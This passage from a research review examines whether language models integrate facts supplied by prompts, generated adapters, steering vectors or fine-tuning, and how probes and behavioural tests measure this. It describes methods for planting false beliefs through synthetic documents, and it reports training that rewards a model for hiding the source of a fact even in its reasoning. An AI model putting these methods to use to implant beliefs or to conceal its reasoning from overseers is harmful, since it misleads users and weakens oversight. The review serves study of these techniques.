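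The highest score in the single-chain test, 96.38 per cent, came from a shortcut, and with two chains it fell to under 2 per cent. The shortcut doesn't fully explain the fall. A model that simply picked a curator from the prompt should have named each of the two about half the time, but 88 per cent of its answers matched no name in either chain. (According to the paper's text, the model mostly gave intermediate names here, but the paper's table puts those at 4 to 5 per cent per chain.) The second chain therefore seems to have disrupted the model in some other way too, so the low score doesn't measure composition alone.

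Some failures may be spelling mistakes. In a three-step version of the test, with one fact from each source, the model wrote "Wamjol Myrfeol" for the invented name "Wamjov Myrfeol", and the strict scoring counted this as matching nothing. The model reached the right answer in 22 to 68 per cent of cases in this version, depending on the order. When there were two chains, it chose each chain's final name at similar rates whichever chain the question was about, so these scores are not good evidence of composition either.

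If rotation meant that a model was only imitating its source, the prompt should have done no better than the adapter in these composition tests, but it did much better. The comparison is limited in an important way because Zheng and colleagues measured the geometry on false statements about real things but tested composition on invented facts that contradict nothing. They did not check whether a model that places the museum in Brazil because of the prompt would also name the Brazilian real as the currency used in its gift shop.

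### When an adapter is too weak to override a fact

In the three-way conflicts, answers that stayed with the base model had the strongest stored facts. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, explain this as a contest between two margins:

stored margin = logit(stored answer) − logit(document's answer), without the adapter

adapter margin = change in logit(document's answer) − change in logit(stored answer)

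The model gives the document's answer when the adapter margin is larger than the stored margin. Suppose the base model scores "London" 6 points above "Birmingham" as the capital of the United Kingdom (the stored margin), and an adapter generated from a document about Birmingham shifts the scores 4 points toward "Birmingham" (the adapter margin). The model still answers "London". If the adapter's contribution is scaled up by a factor of 1.75, the shift becomes 7 points and the model answers "Birmingham".

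The inequality is arithmetic. The empirical claim is that the adapter margin stays roughly the same across documents, while the stored margin grows with how often the fact appeared in training. Cheng and colleagues argue that the adapter margin stays roughly constant because hypernetworks learn by reproducing documents, regardless of what the main model has already learned about their subject.

They tested this with Doc-to-LoRA, another hypernetwork, on 194 questions about documents that contradict known facts. When they grouped the questions by how strongly the original answer was stored in Gemma-2B, the success rate for overriding it fell from 68 per cent in the weakest group to 16 per cent in the strongest. Mistral-7B showed less of a gradient, with success rates of 55 to 59 per cent in the three weakest groups and 19 per cent in the strongest, which had only 16 questions.

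Making the adapters stronger raised their success rate, so the right information was evidently present in them but too weak to prevail. Cheng and colleagues multiplied A by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where the adapter was largest. Gemma's success on the best-established facts, such as the chemical formula of water, rose from 46.4 to 60.9 per cent. A stronger boost, applied only when the base model gave a confident answer of its own, raised it to 71.0 per cent. In Qwen-4B, the largest adapter layers were about a quarter the size of Gemma's, and a factor of 3 raised success from 33.3 to 73.9 per cent.

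This account concerns the size of the adapter's update relative to the state, so it does not conflict with the finding that the state's length has little effect on the answer. If a state has length 10 and the adapter adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it, the state turns by 27 degrees. If the update is 1.75 times as large, the state turns by 41 degrees. Strengthening an adapter therefore turns the state further, so an explanation by magnitude is compatible with one by rotation.

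Cheng and colleagues also tested composition and got very different results from Zheng and colleagues. For example, a document might say that an invented company has its headquarters in Portland, Oregon, and answering the question would also require knowing the capital of Oregon. Doc-to-LoRA scored 68 per cent with Gemma and 78 per cent with both Mistral and Qwen, while SHINE scored 0.25 per cent when the adapter supplied the first fact and the base model supplied the second. The failure to combine facts is therefore unlikely to affect all generated adapters.

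The scoring was more lenient, though. An answer counted if the expected word appeared anywhere in a response of up to 64 tokens, so a response could mention both Portland and Salem and still count, whereas Zheng and colleagues told their model to give only the name. The test also had only 50 questions and no second chain to detect shortcuts.

Boosting did not improve Gemma's score on these questions, which was 68 per cent with and without the simple boost and 64 per cent with the stronger one. An adapter can thus become much better at changing an answer without becoming better at supplying facts for inference. Cheng and colleagues still call the boosted knowledge "integrated" because the model gave the document's answer to every wording of a question for 49 of 72 contradicted facts, up from 32. Consistency across wordings is one part of integration, but they did not test what the model inferred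 from the false facts.

### Generated adapters and ordinary fine-tuning

The results from SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA may not carry over to models fine-tuned in the usual way. *Latent Merger* found that generated adapters differ in size from trained ones, and that they concentrate their effect in fewer directions even after all the adapters are rescaled to the same size. A fixed generator that must serve every document may distinguish poorly between similar facts, which would fit the confusion between the two chains.

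In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), generated adapters helped more in the feed-forward layers than in attention, as trained adapters did, which is some evidence that the two kinds are similar. But where an adapter works best tells us little about whether a model can reason with its contents. The two-hop failures in SHINE are therefore a poor guide to how a fine-tuned model would do on belief tests such as those of Slocum and colleagues.

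### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Prompts and weight updates are also related mathematically. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that one can remove a context from the prompt and get exactly the same output by changing the feed-forward weights instead. Let a be the attention output at some token without the context, a + d the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that reads it. The smallest change of weights that does the job is

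ΔW = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W d, so the changed weights turn a into W(a + d), the output the original weights would give with the context present. ΔW has rank one, so it responds to only one direction in its input, and it resembles the matrices that some methods use to edit single facts. In a network with residual connections, replacing the context with a weight change also requires adding a vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector.

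The update depends on the token. If W is the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and d = (0, 3), then ΔW adds 1.5 times the first input number to the second output number, which turns (2, 0) into (2, 3) as required. At another token, where the attention output without context is (0, 2), the same ΔW has no effect. If the context should add (0, 3) there too, that token needs a different update.

Attention in effect works out a new weight update for every token, so no single change of weights generally reproduces a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues approximated a prompt by fitting a fixed update to as many as 100 queries, and the error on new queries shrank as they fitted it to more. An adapter is also a fixed update, which may be part of why a sentence in the prompt is easier to combine with other knowledge than the same sentence in an adapter, although none of these experiments tests this.

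The equivalence holds for any context and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it provides no information about integration. Dherin and colleagues checked it in small transformers trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to within about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to other token positions and later blocks, and suggests models trained on language as a next step.

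### Examples and steering as evidence and prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare prompting and steering by their effect on behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in keeping with some persona, such as one that believes life has no meaning. They also added a steering vector for the persona at various strengths. Their model of the result is

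log odds of the persona's answer = b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and the other four letters are constants that they fitted to the data. In their interpretation, b represents the model's prior belief, the examples add evidence, and steering changes the prior.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona's answer becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, since the square root of 36 is 6. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, this happens after 16 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities across five personas.

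The two methods can thus, within limits, substitute for each other in changing an answer. The formula fails at high steering strengths, steering had no clear effect in some other models, and the tests cover only one way of making steering vectors. "Belief" here means only the probability of a particular reply, so the same curve could come from a model that had taken on the persona's outlook or from one that had merely picked up the pattern of its answers.

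### States that no prompt produces

The same answer can come from different hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state almost surely differs from every state that a prompt could produce. A model with a limited context length can take only finitely many prompts, and each produces one state at a given position and layer. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so the probability that a steered state exactly equals one of them is zero. The proof covers steering vectors computed as differences between average hidden states. Even a vector designed to match a prompt's state at one token will almost surely not match it at the next.

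Mishra and colleagues conclude that prompting and steering are not equivalent mechanisms, and they explicitly disagree with the Bayesian account. But the two results are compatible, because Bigelow and colleagues predict the probabilities of answers and make no claim that the hidden states are identical. The theorem also concerns only exact matches. Even moving a state by a billionth of its length would normally take it out of the set of states that prompts can produce, with no noticeable effect on the output.

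The distance between steered states and the nearest states a prompt can produce matters more in practice. In three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, Mishra and colleagues searched for a prompt of the same length that would reproduce the steered states. The search failed at the first token every time, and the closest tokens usually spelled out the original, unsteered prompt. This suggests a considerable gap, but such a search can't cover all prompts, and Mishra and colleagues leave a general measure of closeness to future work.

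Going the other way, from a prompt to a steering vector that imitates it, is easier. Anyone who has recorded the displacement Δ at a position can add it back there. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask for something harder, which is to replace an added prompt token by steering a token that is already present. Suppose an attention head gives the existing token the unnormalised weight p and value vector v, and would give the added token q and u. The steered token has to take over both roles:

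new weight = p + q

new value = (p v + q u) / (p + q)

Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists if some direction changes the token's attention weight without changing its value. The head's output then matches exactly for one later token, with all other states held fixed. For other tokens, the output matches exactly only if their queries satisfy certain conditions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to how far the queries are from satisfying them. Longer prompts generally make the match worse. The proof covers a single layer, so it doesn't show that a steering vector could have the same effect as a false sentence throughout the network.

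## Tests of whether new information has been integrated or only repeated

Behavioural tests can distinguish whether a model has integrated new information or only repeats it, without assuming anything about hidden states. Models tend to apply facts supplied in a prompt successfully in related tasks, but to abandon them when someone challenges them. Few studies have run such tests and examined hidden states in the same models. Those that did show that a model can represent a planted fact similarly to a true one and still abandon it when someone objects.

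### Four tests and what each can show

If researchers tell a model in the prompt that London is the capital of Poland, they can test multi-step inference by asking which river runs through the Polish capital. They still have to rule out shortcuts, as Zheng and colleagues did by adding a second chain of facts.

A model that has integrated the new information should also be consistent. It should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and it should deny that Warsaw is still the capital of Poland. The denial is the harder test, because a model can answer many reworded questions correctly by copying from the context. Models are not perfectly consistent about facts from training either, so the fair standard is how consistent they are on those facts.

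A test of whether a model keeps a new claim when challenged needs a similar baseline. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user claims expertise, as in the cases Ying and colleagues collected. Giving up the claim about London is therefore little evidence that the model failed to integrate it, unless the model keeps facts from training when given the same objection.

Another test is to remove the context and see whether the claim persists. A claim supplied only in a prompt will not persist, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Without the sentence about London, the model computes exactly what it would have computed if the sentence had never been there. If the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, they may still contain the claim, in which case the context has not been fully removed. This test measures whether the information has been stored, so a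 model could use a claim in every inference during a conversation and still fail.

A model may have integrated new information even if a probe can still decode the old answer from its hidden state. Similarly, someone who learned at school that Pluto is the ninth planet, and later accepted its reclassification, can still recite the old answer. The probe shows only that the old answer is available, and researchers would have to intervene on the hidden state to show that the model still relies on it.

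### Planting false facts in three ways

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The facts fell into four groups by plausibility:

- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
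- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, because an isolated claim leaves too much unspecified. If gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the description also has to state whether a year is still the same length.

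For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The editing method, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute, so they first broke each description into single-sentence edits. For the third method, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 model-written documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles and textbook passages, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a marker at the start of each model-written document kept Llama from mentioning the fact in unrelated answers.

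Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false or the true version. The researchers dropped ambiguous responses, so a model that usually hedged could still score highly on its few clear answers. The group of recent events is also a weak test of conflict, because the real events were surprising and the unedited model often gave answers that fitted the false versions.

### Which facts survived

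Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use planted facts in practical tasks and indirect inferences, although results in the practical tasks were worse for egregious facts. Some effects extended to distant topics, as when a model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the likelihood of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often planting one consequence of a fact without the others.

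In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the planted fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns. Facts planted by prompting lost much of their support, while most facts planted through synthetic documents held up. The exceptions were mainly egregiously false facts. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

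Slocum and colleagues infer from the prompted facts' failure on the test of resistance that prompting had not changed the model's underlying belief. The test doesn't fully support this inference, because an instruction to distrust what the model was taught may simply override an earlier instruction to accept it. Jeripity Venkata found that models often follow whichever instruction they get about sources. A person who believed a forged letter would also stop believing its claims on learning that it was forged, so the failure doesn't show that the model was only pretending before the challenge.

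More reasoning had little effect on facts planted with documents. The researchers planted six facts in Qwen3-32B and prompted it to look for contradictions, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. This rarely changed its answers. Some transcripts included the usual advice to bake a cake at 350 °F but still ended with the planted 450 °F.

### What the probes found

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter models, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied the probes to the planted facts and counted how often a probe classified the false version as true and the original as false. This happened for most prompted facts and most facts from synthetic documents. Egregious facts were again the main exception.

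The probe classified the prompted facts as true, but the model stopped asserting them when challenged. A truth probe of this kind therefore can't test whether a model will keep asserting a fact under challenge.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and included 20 facts they had not planted in the test. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but when the facts were planted with synthetic documents, they missed all five false recent events and three of the five false earlier events.

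Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may not reflect disbelief. Part of the probe's direction responded to hypothetical scenarios and part to how ordinary a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, so the probe may have detected their style. The true planted facts partly control for this, because they also came from synthetic documents. When the researchers left those facts out of the probe's training, the probe became better at detecting the false earlier events, which suggests that traces of the planting method help a probe.

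### Training a model to accept its prompt

Prompted facts might be weak because of how models treat prompts, rather than because of prompting itself. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts. Each document came after a special tag containing its false fact. They then put new false facts in the tag, such as that New York is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. They tested inference by asking for the highest national capital in North America, and estimation by asking for the elevation of Canada's capital.

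A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not name the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses that met this test rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the fact in 30 per cent of responses, but excluding those that cited the prompt lowered the rate to 8 per cent. People cite newspapers they trust, so citing a source doesn't imply disbelieving it. The stricter rate therefore undercounts integration, if integration means using a claim in further inference.

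For facts that contradicted earlier knowledge, the trained model did nearly as well on inference and estimation as models fine-tuned on each fact separately. It did worse when challenged. In one test, a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references contradicted its answer. The trained model kept its answer more often than the original model but less often than the separately fine-tuned ones.

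Sutradhar and Roger also measured signs of disbelief in the hidden states. They used a Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that first converts a middle-layer state into its approximate effect on the final layer, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" in its output. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the tag contained a false fact than when it did not. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it might have missed a signal that training had moved. But it still detected disbelief in separately fine-tuned models given a false fact they had not learned, so it can work after fine-tuning.

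When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt but outside the tag, the trained model showed fewer signs of disbelief than the original model, but more than it did when the statements were inside the tag. The trained model had learned to treat tagged text in a particular way, and the same sentence could produce different internal readings depending on where it appeared.

A further stage of training rewarded the model for acting on facts without mentioning their source, even in its written reasoning. This raised the belief rate under push-back, though not to the level of separate fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this stage may only have taught the model not to mention the source, so scores after it are weaker evidence of integration.

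### Context can rearrange representations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*; a different group from Park, Choe and Veitch) showed that a prompt can change how the hidden states for a whole set of words relate to one another. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a grid that the model, Llama-3.1-8B, was not shown. They then gave it a long sequence in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before, and the model had to continue with a valid neighbour.

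They averaged the recent hidden states for each word and measured how close neighbours were:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average state for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours have similar states. It fell as the sequence grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. A two-dimensional plot of the states then looked like the grid.

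In a second experiment, Park and colleagues used the days of the week, whose states normally form a ring, and put them on a new ring in a shuffled order. The old ring remained visible in the two directions along which the states varied most, and the new one appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model's behaviour nevertheless followed the new order well.

Researchers dispute whether the rearrangement helps the model. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours, so a model can always make a valid step by copying whatever followed the current word earlier. Removing the attention heads that do this copying made performance substantially worse. Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not rise as expected for a model that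 copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. Their argument does not rule out copying that grows stronger with each repetition.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) mixed steps from a grid and a ring in the same context. The more evidence there was for the ring, the later the model switched to following the grid, which the paper describes as incompatible with simple copying. This inference is uncertain where the two structures share words, because a head that divides its attention among all earlier occurrences of a word would also give less weight to grid neighbours when ring neighbours were common.

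### Representations that a model does not use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such a grid for anything else. They call a representation "inert" for a task if researchers can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response. They call it "flexibly deployable" if the model can use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. Flexible deployability is close to integration as defined here.

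Their first experiment changed only the format. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B continued a sequence well when it was in the model's own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and the model had to start a new reply. The grid was about equally clear in the hidden states in both formats, and if anything slightly clearer when the sequence was in the user's message, so the few formatting tokens between the sequence and the answer impaired the models' use of the geometry rather than the geometry itself.

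The second experiment required a new inference. After the sequence, the model saw up to ten pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two rows down the grid, and had to apply the rule to another word. The best accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid was about 40 per cent. For a rule that moved only one row, picking a neighbour at random would give about 33 per cent. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so difficulty with the rule doesn't explain the low accuracy. The hidden states for the example words also showed the grid less clearly than those for the original sequence.

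One possible cause is the order of computation. At each layer, a position can use only what earlier positions have computed up to that layer. If the grid forms late in the network, few layers remain in which later words can use it. Lepori and colleagues suggest making the structure available to earlier layers but did not try it.

They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. Some applied the rules moderately well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. Newer models may do better. The researchers had no access to these models' hidden states, so the tests don't measure the geometry of their representations.

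These experiments use arbitrary arrangements of words, and only the weekday arrangement contradicts anything the model had learned. They still show that a model can thoroughly reorganise its internal representations without using the new structure.

### Straighter paths through the hidden states

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured another change in Gemma-2-27B. They treated the states at successive words as points on a path. The step from one point to the next is v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between consecutive steps:

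c_k = arccos( v_(k+1) · v_k / (‖v_(k+1)‖ ‖v_k‖) )

A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has an angle of 0 degrees, and one through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an angle of 90 degrees. Straightening is the average angle in the first layer minus the average in a later layer. It describes the path within one run, whereas Δ compares two runs at the same position. A false sentence could therefore shift every state by the same vector without changing the path's angles.

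A straight path should make the next state easier to predict. Paths for ordinary prose straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the words reduced the effect. On a grid task like that of Park and colleagues, paths grew straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightening correlated at 0.99 with the model's scores for valid next words. That figure comes from averages at only five context lengths, and two quantities that both rise with context will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

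A harder version hid the grid behind groups of four related words, such as four animals. The researchers left some pairs out of the context and tested the model on them afterwards. The model still favoured these pairs, and their paths also became straighter, though the effect was about half as large as for the other pairs. This is better evidence of inference than success on pairs the model had already seen, which it could have copied. However, the words in a group had similar meanings, so a copying mechanism that matches similar words as well as identical ones might also succeed.

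The pattern did not hold when the prompt consisted of question-and-answer examples. For countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer grew steadily straighter with more examples. The path through the answer did not change, even though Hosseini and colleagues examined only correct responses. In a set of riddles, the answer path became less straight after eight examples. Paths therefore seem to straighten when the model continues a predictable sequence, not whenever it uses context successfully. The researchers did not alter the paths to see whether predictions changed, and they tested only Gemma 2.

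### Tasks made from the model's own hidden states

Some new distinctions are much easier to learn from context than others. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*. They ran sentences through a model, chose a direction w, and labelled each sentence 1 if w · h was positive and 0 otherwise, where h is the sentence's hidden state. They then put labelled sentences in a prompt and asked the model to label another.

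Most of the directions came from a list ordered by how much the states varied along them. Across eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, labels based on the first eight directions in the list were much easier to learn than labels based on the 32nd or later. For the easier tasks, the final-layer states of the two classes became more compact and easier to separate as examples accumulated.

| Property of the final-layer states | Correlation with accuracy |
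|---|---|
| Ease of separating the classes (capacity) | 0.83 |
| Number of directions within each class | −0.87 |
| Spread within each class | −0.78 |
| Separation relative to spread | 0.71 |

These correlations partly reflect the behaviour itself, because a model that predicts two labels correctly must have final states that differ by label. The correlations also combine different models, tasks and numbers of examples. Measurements in earlier layers, before the predicted label is determined, would be more informative.

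When the model was compared with simple learning rules, its choices most resembled those of a rule that stores the average hidden state for each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. Other rules got more labels right using the same hidden states, so the states contained information that the model did not fully use, as in the grid experiments.

Hidden states can also rotate when a model learns successfully from examples. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), some attention heads moved hidden states into the region associated with a task, and others rotated them within that region towards the correct label.

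### Which measurements cover the same cases

To validate a geometric sign of integration, researchers would need to measure it and run the behavioural tests on the same models and facts. The table shows how much of this they have done.

| Internal measurement | Use in inference | Resistance to challenge | Result where both exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of Δ relative to the correct answer (Zhang and Lin) | No | No | – |
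| Orthogonal part of Δ (Zheng and colleagues) | Same model, other facts | No | – |
| Angle between truth vectors (Adarsh and colleagues) | No | No | – |
| Standard truth probe (Slocum and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Prompted facts looked true and supported inference, but gave way under challenge |
| Signs of disbelief (Sutradhar and Roger) | Yes | Yes | Few signs of disbelief, good inference, weaker resistance |
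| Grid structure (Lepori and colleagues) | Yes | No | Clear structure, poor use |
| Straightening (Hosseini and colleagues) | Withheld word pairs only | No | Straighter paths alongside correct predictions |
| Separation of classes (Xiong and colleagues) | Labelling only | No | Better separation alongside higher accuracy |

The displacement measurements at the top of the table most directly address the question of direction and length, but they have the least behavioural evidence. The table has no column for consistency across wordings because none of these studies compared it with an internal measurement for the same facts. Cheng and colleagues tested rewordings of facts supplied by adapters but did not measure rotation.

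### Do compliant models revert?

Nobody appears to have tested Zhang and Lin's prediction that a compliant model will return to its learned answer after a small change to the context. Several results come close. Models abandoned prompted facts in debates staged by Slocum and colleagues, an instruction to use stored knowledge restored many answers in Jeripity Venkata's tests, and one further exchange undid much of the change in a conversation studied by Lampinen and colleagues. But an objection or a new instruction is a substantial change, and none of these experiments compared reversion with the angle by which the false context had rotated the hidden state.

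If a model returns to its original answer after the prompt is edited, that alone would not show that it had only been repeating the prompt. When "The capital of Poland is London" becomes "Some people joke that the capital of Poland is London", a careful reader should answer Warsaw again. A fair test would change the wording, position or punctuation of the false sentence while keeping its support for the claim equally strong. Researchers could measure the rotation of the hidden representations before the edit and check whether it predicts which answers revert. They would also need to make the same small changes to prompts containing true new information, since those answers might revert just as easily.
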